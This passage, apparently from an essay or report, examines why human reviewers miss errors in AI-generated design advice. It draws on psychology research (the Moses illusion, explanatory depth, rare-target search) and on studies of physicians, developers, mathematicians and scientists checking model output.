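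A smaller group of errors, 8 percent of the wrong answers, is closer to the errors that occur in design. In these, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different. An engineer whose project has one unusual constraint is asking a similar question, and the model's good record on ordinary projects is weak evidence that it will account for that constraint.

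## Why knowledgeable readers miss errors

Before a team builds anything, the main check on a model's design advice is an engineer who reads it. That engineer may miss an error because they don't know the relevant fact, but people also miss errors that contradict what they know. Psychologists have studied such oversights for decades, mostly with trivia questions, household devices and pictures. Their results help explain why design reviews miss errors, though none applies fully to that setting.

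### A wrong word that almost fits

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people usually say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981, after warning participants that some questions might be unanswerable. According to the summary in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), people who knew the facts still gave the ordinary answer to such questions 52.3 percent of the time. The figure fell to 26.5 percent when the wrong name came at the start of a statement that people had to judge true or false. The illusion disappeared when Nixon replaced Moses in the question.

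*The Moses illusion* sets out a common explanation, in which readers detect errors in two steps. They first check roughly whether a question matches what they remember, and inspect the words closely only if something seems off. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so Moses passes the rough check in a question about Noah's ark, but Nixon doesn't.

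Politeness isn't the main reason people answer a question containing a wrong name as if the name were right. Speckmann and Unkelbach let 98 students answer "can't say" to any question, and the students still gave the ordinary answer to 49 percent of the faulty ones. Lack of effort isn't the main cause either, because paying for correct answers in later experiments weakened the illusion only slightly.

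Extra time helps somewhat. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025), 100 people answered questions within five seconds while memorizing a pattern, then answered again with no time limit. Correct responses to questions containing a wrong word rose from 20 to 36 percent, compared with 92 percent on sound questions. But people who missed the wrong word were less confident than when they answered a sound question, so a reviewer who feels a slight doubt about a sentence has some reason to reread it, even if they can't say what is wrong.

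In a design document, the wrong word might be a technical term closely related to the right one. Suppose a model writes, "Because Kafka delivers messages at most once by default, the payment service must handle duplicates." The default is at least once, and at-most-once delivery would not produce duplicates. An engineer who knows both terms could easily miss the mistake, because the rest of the sentence is about the right subject and the advice is sound. Models are likely to make this kind of substitution because they learn to choose words that fit the context.

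Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether expertise helps people notice errors. Graduate students in biology and history looked for errors while answering questions from both fields, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (they were searching for gold). The students did better in their own field but still missed some errors there, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined. In an example from The Conversation, some biology graduate students tried to answer a question that assumed water contains helium, though fewer of them did so than history students.

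The word was in bold, so the experts are unlikely to have skipped it. They probably read it but didn't compare it with what they knew. Highlighting the important claims in a design document may therefore help less than a reviewer would hope.

A missed error can also affect what the reader believes later. *The Conversation* describes experiments in which people picked up false information from stories, and were just as likely to do so when it contradicted something they already knew. An engineer who overlooks a false claim about a database may repeat it in the next design discussion, where colleagues will hear it from someone they trust.

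The percentages from trivia questions don't apply to design review. People answering a trivia question are trying to find the answer, and the error is in a background detail, whereas reviewers are supposed to find errors in the claims themselves and can look things up. The illusion also occurs only when the reader already knows the relevant fact, and many errors in design advice concern facts the reader has never learned.

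### Easy reading and the feeling of understanding

People also judge a text partly by how easily they can read it. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach's summary, Song and Schwarz (2008) found that people fell for the Moses illusion less often when the question was harder to process. Models write clear, orderly prose whether or not the content is right. Architecture diagrams that models generated from written requirements were likewise easy to read, but hard to trace back to the requirements.

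Clear writing can make readers feel that they understand a mechanism when they don't. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called people's overestimate of such understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
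3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

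One possible cause is that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how its parts produce the result, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. An engineer may feel that they understand Kafka's exactly-once setting because they know what it is for and how to switch it on. If they had to write down each step between reading an order and saving the new position, they would have to decide whether the transaction covers the call to the payment provider, but a model's fluent explanation lets them skip that exercise.

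Experience doesn't reliably remove the illusion. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that educated people judged their understanding of generally familiar topics accurately but overrated it in the subject they had studied at college. The study attributes this to their not noticing how much detail they had forgotten. Someone who ran Cassandra five years ago may likewise remember being an expert without noticing how much they have forgotten about its settings. In the Vendetect case, the reviewer who found Claude's false diagnosis plausible had written the function months before.

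Asking a reviewer to explain one part of a design might make them more careful about the whole design. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the other five. Rating something twice can itself lower the second rating, but the effect also appeared in two further experiments with a comparison group who explained nothing.

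However, these studies measured how people rate their own understanding, and a humbler reviewer won't necessarily find more errors. A person who can't explain how a zipper works may still recognise a false explanation of one. The studies are better evidence of why reviewers feel ready to approve a design than of how many errors they miss.

### Rare errors

Most of what a model writes about a design is right, so reviewers are looking for something rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) gives the usual explanation that people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target when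 targets are rare. They still miss fewer targets in total, about three in 1,000 pictures instead of 35, so a team shouldn't prefer a worse model just to keep its reviewers alert.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the kinds that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Similarly, an engineer who often catches outdated version numbers may still miss a conflict between two network cards that comes up once in a career.

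The main challenge to applying these results is *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007). Twenty young adults looked for tools among pictures of toys, clothes and other objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
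| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Among people who could correct themselves, the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Many of the misses had been slips by people who saw the tool only after pressing the wrong key. Participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, whereas radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a large study that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy.

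But in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher estimates that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that breast screening misses. So experts disagree about how much rarity affects trained people who have time to look.

Design reviewers have minutes or hours and can withdraw an approval, so hasty key presses don't explain the errors they miss. But they can correct only the errors they notice, and a missing constraint is harder to notice than a hammer in a picture because nothing on the page shows it. Evidence from reading is more relevant. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, people caught more of the wrong terms in questions when such errors were more common. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves and makes fewer of them, though the size of the drop in design review is unknown.

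### Confidence borrowed from the model

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Models often justify design advice at length. The extra arguments can help a reviewer who checks them, because any of them might turn out to be false, but if the reviewer only reads them, they mainly give the impression that somebody has thought the matter through.

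Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when an assistant is confidently wrong. Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. Some participants could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

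In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the assistant consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt a model's output with minimal scrutiny. They describe it as a broader habit than automation bias, which they associate with specific errors in using automated tools. In cognitive surrender, the person stops reasoning about the problem.

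The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps. Half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows the share of correct answers, including those from people who had the assistant but didn't consult it.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
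| Third, without payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With payment and feedback, people rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice they had asked for, up from 20 percent without them. But the harm from a wrong assistant didn't clearly shrink. Compared with having no assistant, it lowered scores by 12 points without payment and feedback and by 19 points with them. That difference could be chance, because each person in this experiment answered only one question without the assistant. Engineers who choose a database don't get such immediate feedback.

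The 80 percent figure overstates how often people deferred to the assistant. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, and more than half of the answers given without the assistant were wrong. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents before asking the assistant would count as following it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm, although that average includes people who ignored the assistant.

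In the first experiment, access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Part of that increase was justified. If half of the assistant's answers were right, people who had it were correct about 51 percent of the time, roughly five points more often than people without it. But their confidence rose by nearly 12 points, so they became more overconfident. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant did not become significantly less confident.

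Across all the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Participants didn't need any expertise, and a wrong answer cost them at most 20 cents and a lottery entry. An assistant that is wrong half the time is also far less reliable than the models engineers use. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. An engineer whose model has been right 50 times in a row can reasonably trust it, but that trust gives no protection when the model is wrong.

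### Approving code instead of writing it

Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that working with AI removes a check that was built into programming. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. If a model writes the change and it passes the automatic tests, they can approve it without understanding it, and nothing external will show whether they do. They have to judge their own understanding, and the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that people do this badly. Spinellis thinks that junior programmers face the greater risk because they lack the skills needed to judge the work.

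An engineer who designs a payment system alone must decide when the service should save its position in the topic, and may then ask what happens if it crashes just before saving. When a model supplies the finished design, the engineer never has to make that decision and so may not think to ask about the crash.

Spinellis bases this argument on general psychological findings, not on a comparison of people who write code with people who approve it. The argument also overstates how dependable the old check was. Programmers have always been able to copy a fragment and adjust it until it works, and an engineer can switch on Kafka's exactly-once setting by hand without knowing what it covers. Reviewers also approved code they only half understood before language models existed. But a human author usually understood the code at least partly and could draw on that understanding to answer questions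 about it. When a model writes the design and a person merely approves it, the team may have no such author.

Reviewers of a model's advice also lose some of the signs they use to find other people's mistakes. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people tend to make errors at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who makes one calculus mistake will usually make others, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Tiredness and distraction also make human errors more predictable. They argue that a model makes errors at seemingly random points and sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

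These differences undermine a common way of reviewing a colleague's work. A senior engineer might check the two hardest parts of a proposal closely and, if they are right, skim the rest, because someone who understands transactions probably also knows which container program is current. A model can do the hard part very well and still get the easy part wrong. ChatGPT's plan for the hotel-booking application used a suitable method for calls between services but relied on Docker, even though the team wanted an easy deployment.

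The errors of current models, at least, are less random than Schneier and Sanders claim. The model that Sahu and colleagues tested was far more accurate about hardware than about software, and GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on easy questions clustered on a few of them. Some models also decline questions they can't answer. But a reviewer can't infer these patterns from experience with people. Someone used to working with human colleagues would find it hard to guess that changing one detail of an easy puzzle could make a model fail it every time.

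### Knowing many components or knowing one

All these effects can occur even when the reader knows the relevant fact. Often, though, the reader is an architect who knows a little about many components, and the error is in a detail that only a specialist in one of them would know.

Suppose a design has 12 components and the reviewer knows two of them deeply. The reviewer catches 80 percent of the subtle errors in those two and 20 percent of the errors in the other ten. If a single error is equally likely to be in any of the 12, the chance of catching it is:

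(2/12 × 0.8) + (10/12 × 0.2) = 0.30

These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a very good specialist can be a mediocre reviewer of a whole design. Raising the reviewer's performance on the two familiar components from 80 to 100 percent would add only about three points to the total, while raising it from 20 to 40 percent on the others would add nearly 17.

Errors in the way components work together are even harder to catch. Twelve components form 66 pairs, and someone with deep knowledge of two components knows both sides of only one pair. On a panel of 12 specialists, each in a different component, nobody knows both sides of any pair. In Sahu and colleagues' network plan, specialists in PacketSpray and RDMA would each have known which cards their own technology needs. To find the conflict, they would have had to compare the two sets of requirements with each other and with the list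 of cards the company owned.

Some errors can be caught by one specialist working alone. In the online shop, a Kafka specialist would know that the transaction excludes outside calls, and a payments specialist would know that any charge might be repeated after a crash. An architect who knows only the main features of both products would know neither fact, and may assume from the phrase "exactly once" that the charge can't be repeated.

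Breadth also makes it harder for people to see what they don't know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. An architect who can get a good summary of any component in seconds may come to feel familiar with all 12.

### Whether specialists catch errors in their own field

Specialists may be better at catching errors than the research on illusions suggests. Cantor and Marsh found that expertise helped, and engineers who had just studied HDFS gave low ratings to many of the wrong answers about it. Besides knowing the facts, specialists reading about their own component remember past failures and can run a quick test. Even people who fell for the Moses illusion showed some sign of doubt, and a specialist is better placed to turn that doubt into a specific objection.

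On the other hand, graduate students missed marked errors in their own subjects, and people overrate their understanding of subjects they once studied. But a graduate student answering trivia questions has less at stake than an engineer who will be on call when the system fails. The most reasonable guess from these experiments is that specialists catch most, but not all, errors in their own component and do much worse outside it. Trials with physicians, developers and other professionals test parts of this guess more directly.

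To settle this for design, researchers could give specialists and architects the same set of realistic proposals. Many would contain no errors, and the rest would contain a few planted errors that sound right, some in each specialist's own component and some elsewhere. Afterwards, everyone would answer factual questions, such as whether a Kafka transaction covers a call to a payment provider. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error.

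If reviewers who correctly answer questions about the relevant facts also caught nearly all the errors, the main problem is missing knowledge, and a team should send each part of a design to someone who knows it. But if many specialists state a fact correctly after approving a proposal that contradicts it, the team also needs a procedure that makes reviewers use what they know. For example, reviewers could write down what happens at each step of the design before they see the model's explanation.

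## What experiments with professionals found

A search found no trials in which architects reviewed design proposals with planted errors. *Software Architecture Meets LLMs* (2025) reviews 14 articles that apply language models to architecture, and none of them is about evaluating qualities such as how easily a system can evolve. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluations in the field are also often small.

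The closest evidence comes from experiments with physicians, consultants, developers, mathematicians and other scientists. In some, the researchers planted the errors, so they knew how many there were and could measure the harm. Others used errors a model had made on its own, which are more realistic, but any that everyone missed could not be counted.

### Physicians who got wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, as well as conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians got sound recommendations for all six cases. For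 the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle and clinically significant, but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians scored the answers, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in.

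| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Implied score in the three flawed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 61.7% |

The last column estimates the drop in the flawed cases alone, assuming both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice. On that assumption, the reasoning score was about 23 points lower where the advice was wrong. The average difference across all cases was only 12 points because half of the second group's cases had sound advice. If the errors also made physicians distrust some of the good advice, the drop in the flawed cases was somewhat smaller. With only 22 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation. After statistical adjustment, the difference in average reasoning scores was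 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

On these assumptions, the physicians still made the right diagnosis in about three of every five flawed cases. They didn't necessarily catch the error in all of those cases, because only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest never saw the flawed advice. If the other 30 percent did as well as the group with sound advice, those who consulted ChatGPT were right in only about half of the flawed cases.

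Even after 20 hours of training, physicians were still vulnerable to errors that they had the medical knowledge to find. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

### Being misled and losing help

The comparison group in this trial received correct advice rather than no advice. The gap between the groups therefore combines the effect of seeing a wrong recommendation with the effect of not seeing a correct one.

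The trial doesn't show how much of the gap came from wrong advice and how much from help the physicians didn't get. If they would have scored 80 percent on the flawed cases working alone, wrong advice lowered their scores by about 18 points, and the missing help accounts for the remaining 5. If they would have scored 65 percent alone, wrong advice lowered their scores by only about 3 points, and the missing help accounts for about 20.

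Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources, and found that access did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. That suggests the lack of correct advice made little difference and the wrong advice caused most of the harm. However, the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and probably benefited more from correct advice, so it remains unclear how much of the harm came from the wrong advice.

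*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, including some who worked without AI. Some of the consultants worked on a business problem chosen to be beyond what GPT-4 could do reliably. The problem came with a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the answer right than those who worked without it. Because the comparison group had no AI help, this difference can't be explained by GPT-4 merely failing to help.

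The consultants' task resembles a design problem with a constraint that appears once in a long set of notes. But the researchers picked a task that the model does badly, so the 19 points measure the harm when a model is wrong, not how often it is wrong.

The same caution applies to the result for physicians. ChatGPT's advice was wrong in half of their cases, far more often than in ordinary use. If it were wrong in one case in 20 and each error lowered performance by 23 points, the average drop would be little more than one point, and good advice in the other 19 cases might well outweigh it. But people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the drop per error could exceed 23 points.

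It is also hard to say whether engineers would do better or worse than these physicians. The physicians had to think about the case because they had to write and defend their own diagnosis, while an engineer can approve a model's design with one click. But an engineer can usually take longer than 12 minutes over a costly decision, ask colleagues and try things out. The written cases also contained enough information to reach the right diagnosis, whereas the fact that decides a design review may be in a document nobody has opened, such as an inventory of network cards.

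### A traffic light beside each answer

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a way to reduce the harm. This trial had 72 AI-trained physicians, six cases and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups got recommendations with clinically significant errors in three of the cases.

One group also saw two kinds of warning. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was a numerical rating of each recommendation with a traffic-light colour, based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

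The comparison is cleaner than in the earlier trial, because both groups faced the same errors and differed only in the warnings. The average also includes the cases with sound advice, so it already reflects any good recommendations that physicians rejected because of a low rating. But the researchers tested the two warnings only together. The ratings of individual cases probably produced most of the difference between the groups, because a physician can't use an overall accuracy figure to identify which three recommendations are wrong.

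That rating is less reliable if the models behind it share an error. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three models were not especially likely to share them. But models may share natural errors, as GPT-4o and its smaller version did in the HDFS tests. If all three rating models wrongly accepted that Kafka's exactly-once setting prevents double charges, the team running the online shop would see a green light beside the wrong answer and have even less reason to check it.

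### Judging a case before reading the model's answer

If a model's answer shapes how people see a problem, they might do better to form their own view first. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 153 primary care physicians, who had an average of six years' experience. Each looked at photographs of 12 skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Half of the design concerned the order of events:

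- In one version, physicians made a diagnosis, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- In the other version, they saw the suggestion with the photograph and made a diagnosis, then reconsidered it with the suggestion hidden.

The suggestions came from a program trained to classify images, not from a language model, and were right about 79 percent of the time. Physicians saw each suggestion either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, such as similar images or a written rationale from the language model GPT-4V.

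The study has attracted attention for its reassuring finding that wrong suggestions barely changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's DBMI, the lead author's department, describes expertise as a firewall.

The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time, since they had to name a disease from a photograph with no patient history. Wrong advice can't lower accuracy much from there. If a physician would have named one wrong disease but copied a different wrong one from the AI, the physician was misled, but the accuracy score is the same.

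A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students did the same task as the physicians and relied more on the AI. Expertise also seemed to matter in a separate, easier task, in which 623 people without medical training judged whether a photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. When they saw written explanations from the language model, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. When they saw only the AI's prediction, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. An architect reading about an unfamiliar component is probably somewhere between these people and the physicians.

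To study the effect of showing the AI's suggestion first, Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who got written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. They also report that seeing a wrong suggestion first led to worse outcomes. Across all the cases, however, the order did not significantly affect physicians' final accuracy.

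The 19-point difference amounts to only three or four people, because the study split 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 in each. The measure can also count physicians as deferential when they aren't. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 percent of the time would have a 78 percent chance (0.885²) of getting two cases with wrong suggestions wrong, and would then count as deferential. This affects both orders, so it doesn't create a difference between them, but it makes a real one harder to measure.

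Despite this, the researchers recommend that people commit to their own answer first. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports the suggestion that a system could require a hypothesis from the user before offering other possibilities. This seems a sensible precaution for engineers, mainly because it takes little effort and did not visibly reduce accuracy in the study, though there is little evidence that it prevents errors.

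How much it would help to sketch a design before asking the model depends on the error. In the refrigerator example, an engineer who tried to choose a database first would have to ask how many readings arrive per second, and would then notice that the model had assumed far more. But an engineer who has never heard that Stripe may drop an idempotency key after 24 hours will leave the time limit out of their own sketch too, so comparing the two designs won't reveal the omission.

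### Developers reading answers and code

In 2023, Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University studied ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions* reports that 52 percent of the answers were wrong. Models have since improved so much that this figure is only of historical interest.

When 12 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, they preferred ChatGPT's answer 39 percent of the time, and 77 percent of the answers they preferred were wrong. They could identify errors only when these were obvious. When an error was hard to verify, they often missed it or underestimated how serious it was. Seven of the 12 said that logical explanations and readable, comprehensive solutions had made them believe a wrong answer.

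These errors occurred naturally, and the contrast between obvious and hidden ones is what one would expect if fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. But 12 people is a very small sample, and the 77 percent figure depends partly on how many wrong answers the researchers showed them. Programming answers are also easier to test than architectural advice.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) examined whether developers check code more carefully when they believe that a model wrote it. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, who had worked in the industry for an average of seven years. Each practitioner reviewed four Python files, with up to ten minutes per file, while a device tracked their eyes.

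People had written all of the code. The researchers took it from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, then marked some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, so any average difference in behaviour should come from the label.

Participants looked at complex code for longer when it was labelled. For one passage of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent. It made almost no difference for passages that people normally read in less than 20 seconds. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, even though many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

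The researchers planted faults in the files, such as wrong variables and faulty checks, to make the reviews realistic. But they told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed, and they didn't measure who found the faults, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful. Khojah and colleagues think it didn't make the reviews more thorough, but the length of eye movements is an indirect measure of thoroughness, and a reviewer can think harder about a line without reading it in smaller steps. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more of the faults. The participants wrote comments on each file, so researchers could still count the faults they mentioned.

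The interviews suggest a different risk, that a reviewer who trusts the model's logic and checks its style instead could easily miss a subtle error. Twelve of the 32 participants changed what they looked for when they saw the label. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical mistakes and concentrated on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. The worry is reasonable but untested, because nobody compared the two groups' success.

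Fourteen participants used the prompt included in the label. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether the model had done what its user asked. A design reviewer could similarly check a proposal against the conversation behind it. In the refrigerator example, the reviewer would find that the engineer never mentioned a high write volume.

### Mathematicians checking proofs

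A mathematical proof is a better test of close reading than most software, because a proof is supposed to contain everything a specialist needs to check it. In the First Proof project, mathematicians pose problems from their research that they have solved but not yet published. Experts then examine the proofs that AI systems produce, which contain the systems' own errors rather than planted ones.

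The organisers released the first ten problems in February 2026. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the organisers' own tests, models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. Experts soon questioned some outside submissions that had looked credible at first.

One of them came from OpenAI, which published attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, the company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had initially believed its proof of the second problem was "likely correct" but now considered it incorrect, based on the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. The error got past OpenAI's initial judgement even though the company had consulted experts about its attempts. But OpenAI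 described the work as a fast sprint, so the case isn't a fair measure of what careful reviewers miss.

Rejecting everything would also have been a mistake. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight problems.

The mathematicians who judged solutions for *RMA* (2026), a paper about AI agents for research mathematics, didn't always agree on which were right. At least three of them judged the solutions to each problem independently, without knowing which system had produced them. *RMA* counted a solution to a first-batch problem as correct or incorrect only when all the experts agreed, and otherwise called it inconclusive. Specialists can disagree even about a proof, which is either valid or not, so a single architect's approval of a design is weaker evidence than a single mathematician's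 approval of a proof.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a more formal procedure for the second batch in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran four AI systems on ten new problems and got 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. They recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, labelled each solution with a random animal name, and gave it to two or three of the referees for that problem. The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit for rejection. A gap counted as minor if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction.

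At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. A pass meant the solution was flawless or needed only minor revisions. Scientific American reported that some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees repeatedly found the systems working out routine steps in meticulous detail but glossing over the hardest ones. Some systems wrote that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions.

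In its proof for the third problem, for example, the system relied on two intermediate results and presented both as consequences of published work, although neither seems to appear in the papers it cited. One of them was false. The referees constructed a counterexample, and all three recommended rejection. A reader who trusted the citations and checked only the steps the system had written out could have accepted the proof.

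Design advice can have the same uneven detail. A model might explain at length how to configure Kafka's topics, partitions and acknowledgements, then add in half a sentence that exactly-once processing handles crashes. A reviewer is likely to check the long explanation and find it sound, but the error is in the half-sentence. A reviewer with limited time should therefore spend more of it on the hardest step than on the longest explanation.

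Sometimes the details were right but the summary was weak. One solution to the first problem had a correct proof, but a referee noted that its description of the strategy was "at best misleading" and possibly false. The referee could disregard the description because the proof didn't depend on it, but a busy colleague in a design review may read only the summary.

Referees also raised at least one false alarm. One found a step unclear in a solution to the second problem, but the step follows directly from a formula in some textbooks.

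The exercise shows that specialists can find deep errors in fluent, technical writing when they have time and are expected to check every step. It can't provide a detection rate, because the referees' verdicts are also the ground truth, so a proof with an error they all missed would count as correct. The systems date from May 2026 and are weaker than today's strongest, but that matters less for a study of how well readers find errors.

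Few companies could afford to review designs this way. Each solution needed at least two expert reports, or at least 78 in total, and many of the referees met in person to write them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced all ten of its solutions for $117. A design document also leaves out much of what a reviewer would need, such as next year's traffic, so even a perfect reviewer couldn't check it as completely as a proof.

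### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

Scientists judged a model's answers to questions about their own papers in the clearest test of whether knowledge is enough to catch errors. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues first worked with three domain experts with 15 to 40 years of research experience. From 68 questions and answers, they built a list of 20 error patterns in seven categories, including invented technical terms, false citations and failures to combine information from several papers.

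In one example, a scientist asked a model how a team had tested an array of microphones before putting it into regular use. The model described a test, with details such as the number of microphones that needed replacing. A model developer who read the answer noted that it lacked crucial information. The scientist noticed this too, but also saw that the answer got the sequence of tests wrong and left out the test from which the team learned most of what it did about improving the array. An outsider could not have known from the answer that this other test existed.

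The researchers then watched ten other scientists evaluate answers about their own papers. The scientists readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers. When they used the list of error patterns, they also found problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle hallucinations and wrong citations.

The study had only ten participants and no comparison group, so the errors they found can't all be attributed to the list. Participants might have found some of them just by rereading the answer, and the researchers say only that the list appeared to help. The study also doesn't show how many natural errors went unnoticed.

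Still, lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of these oversights, since the readers had written the papers. Some may have forgotten details, but if they recognised a problem as soon as the list directed their attention to it, they must have known enough to find it. For errors like these, knowing specifically what to look for may help a reviewer more than another course on the subject.

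## Which checks find errors that reading misses

The list of error patterns helped scientists by directing their attention, but they still had to judge whether each sentence was right. Some checks depend much less on that judgement. If an engineer can make a false claim produce a visible result, such as a second charge on a test card, it doesn't matter how convincing the claim sounded. When no such test is practical, a team can use a program to compare written requirements, follow up references or ask another model, but these checks depend more on what somebody already believes about the design.

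### Counting the charges

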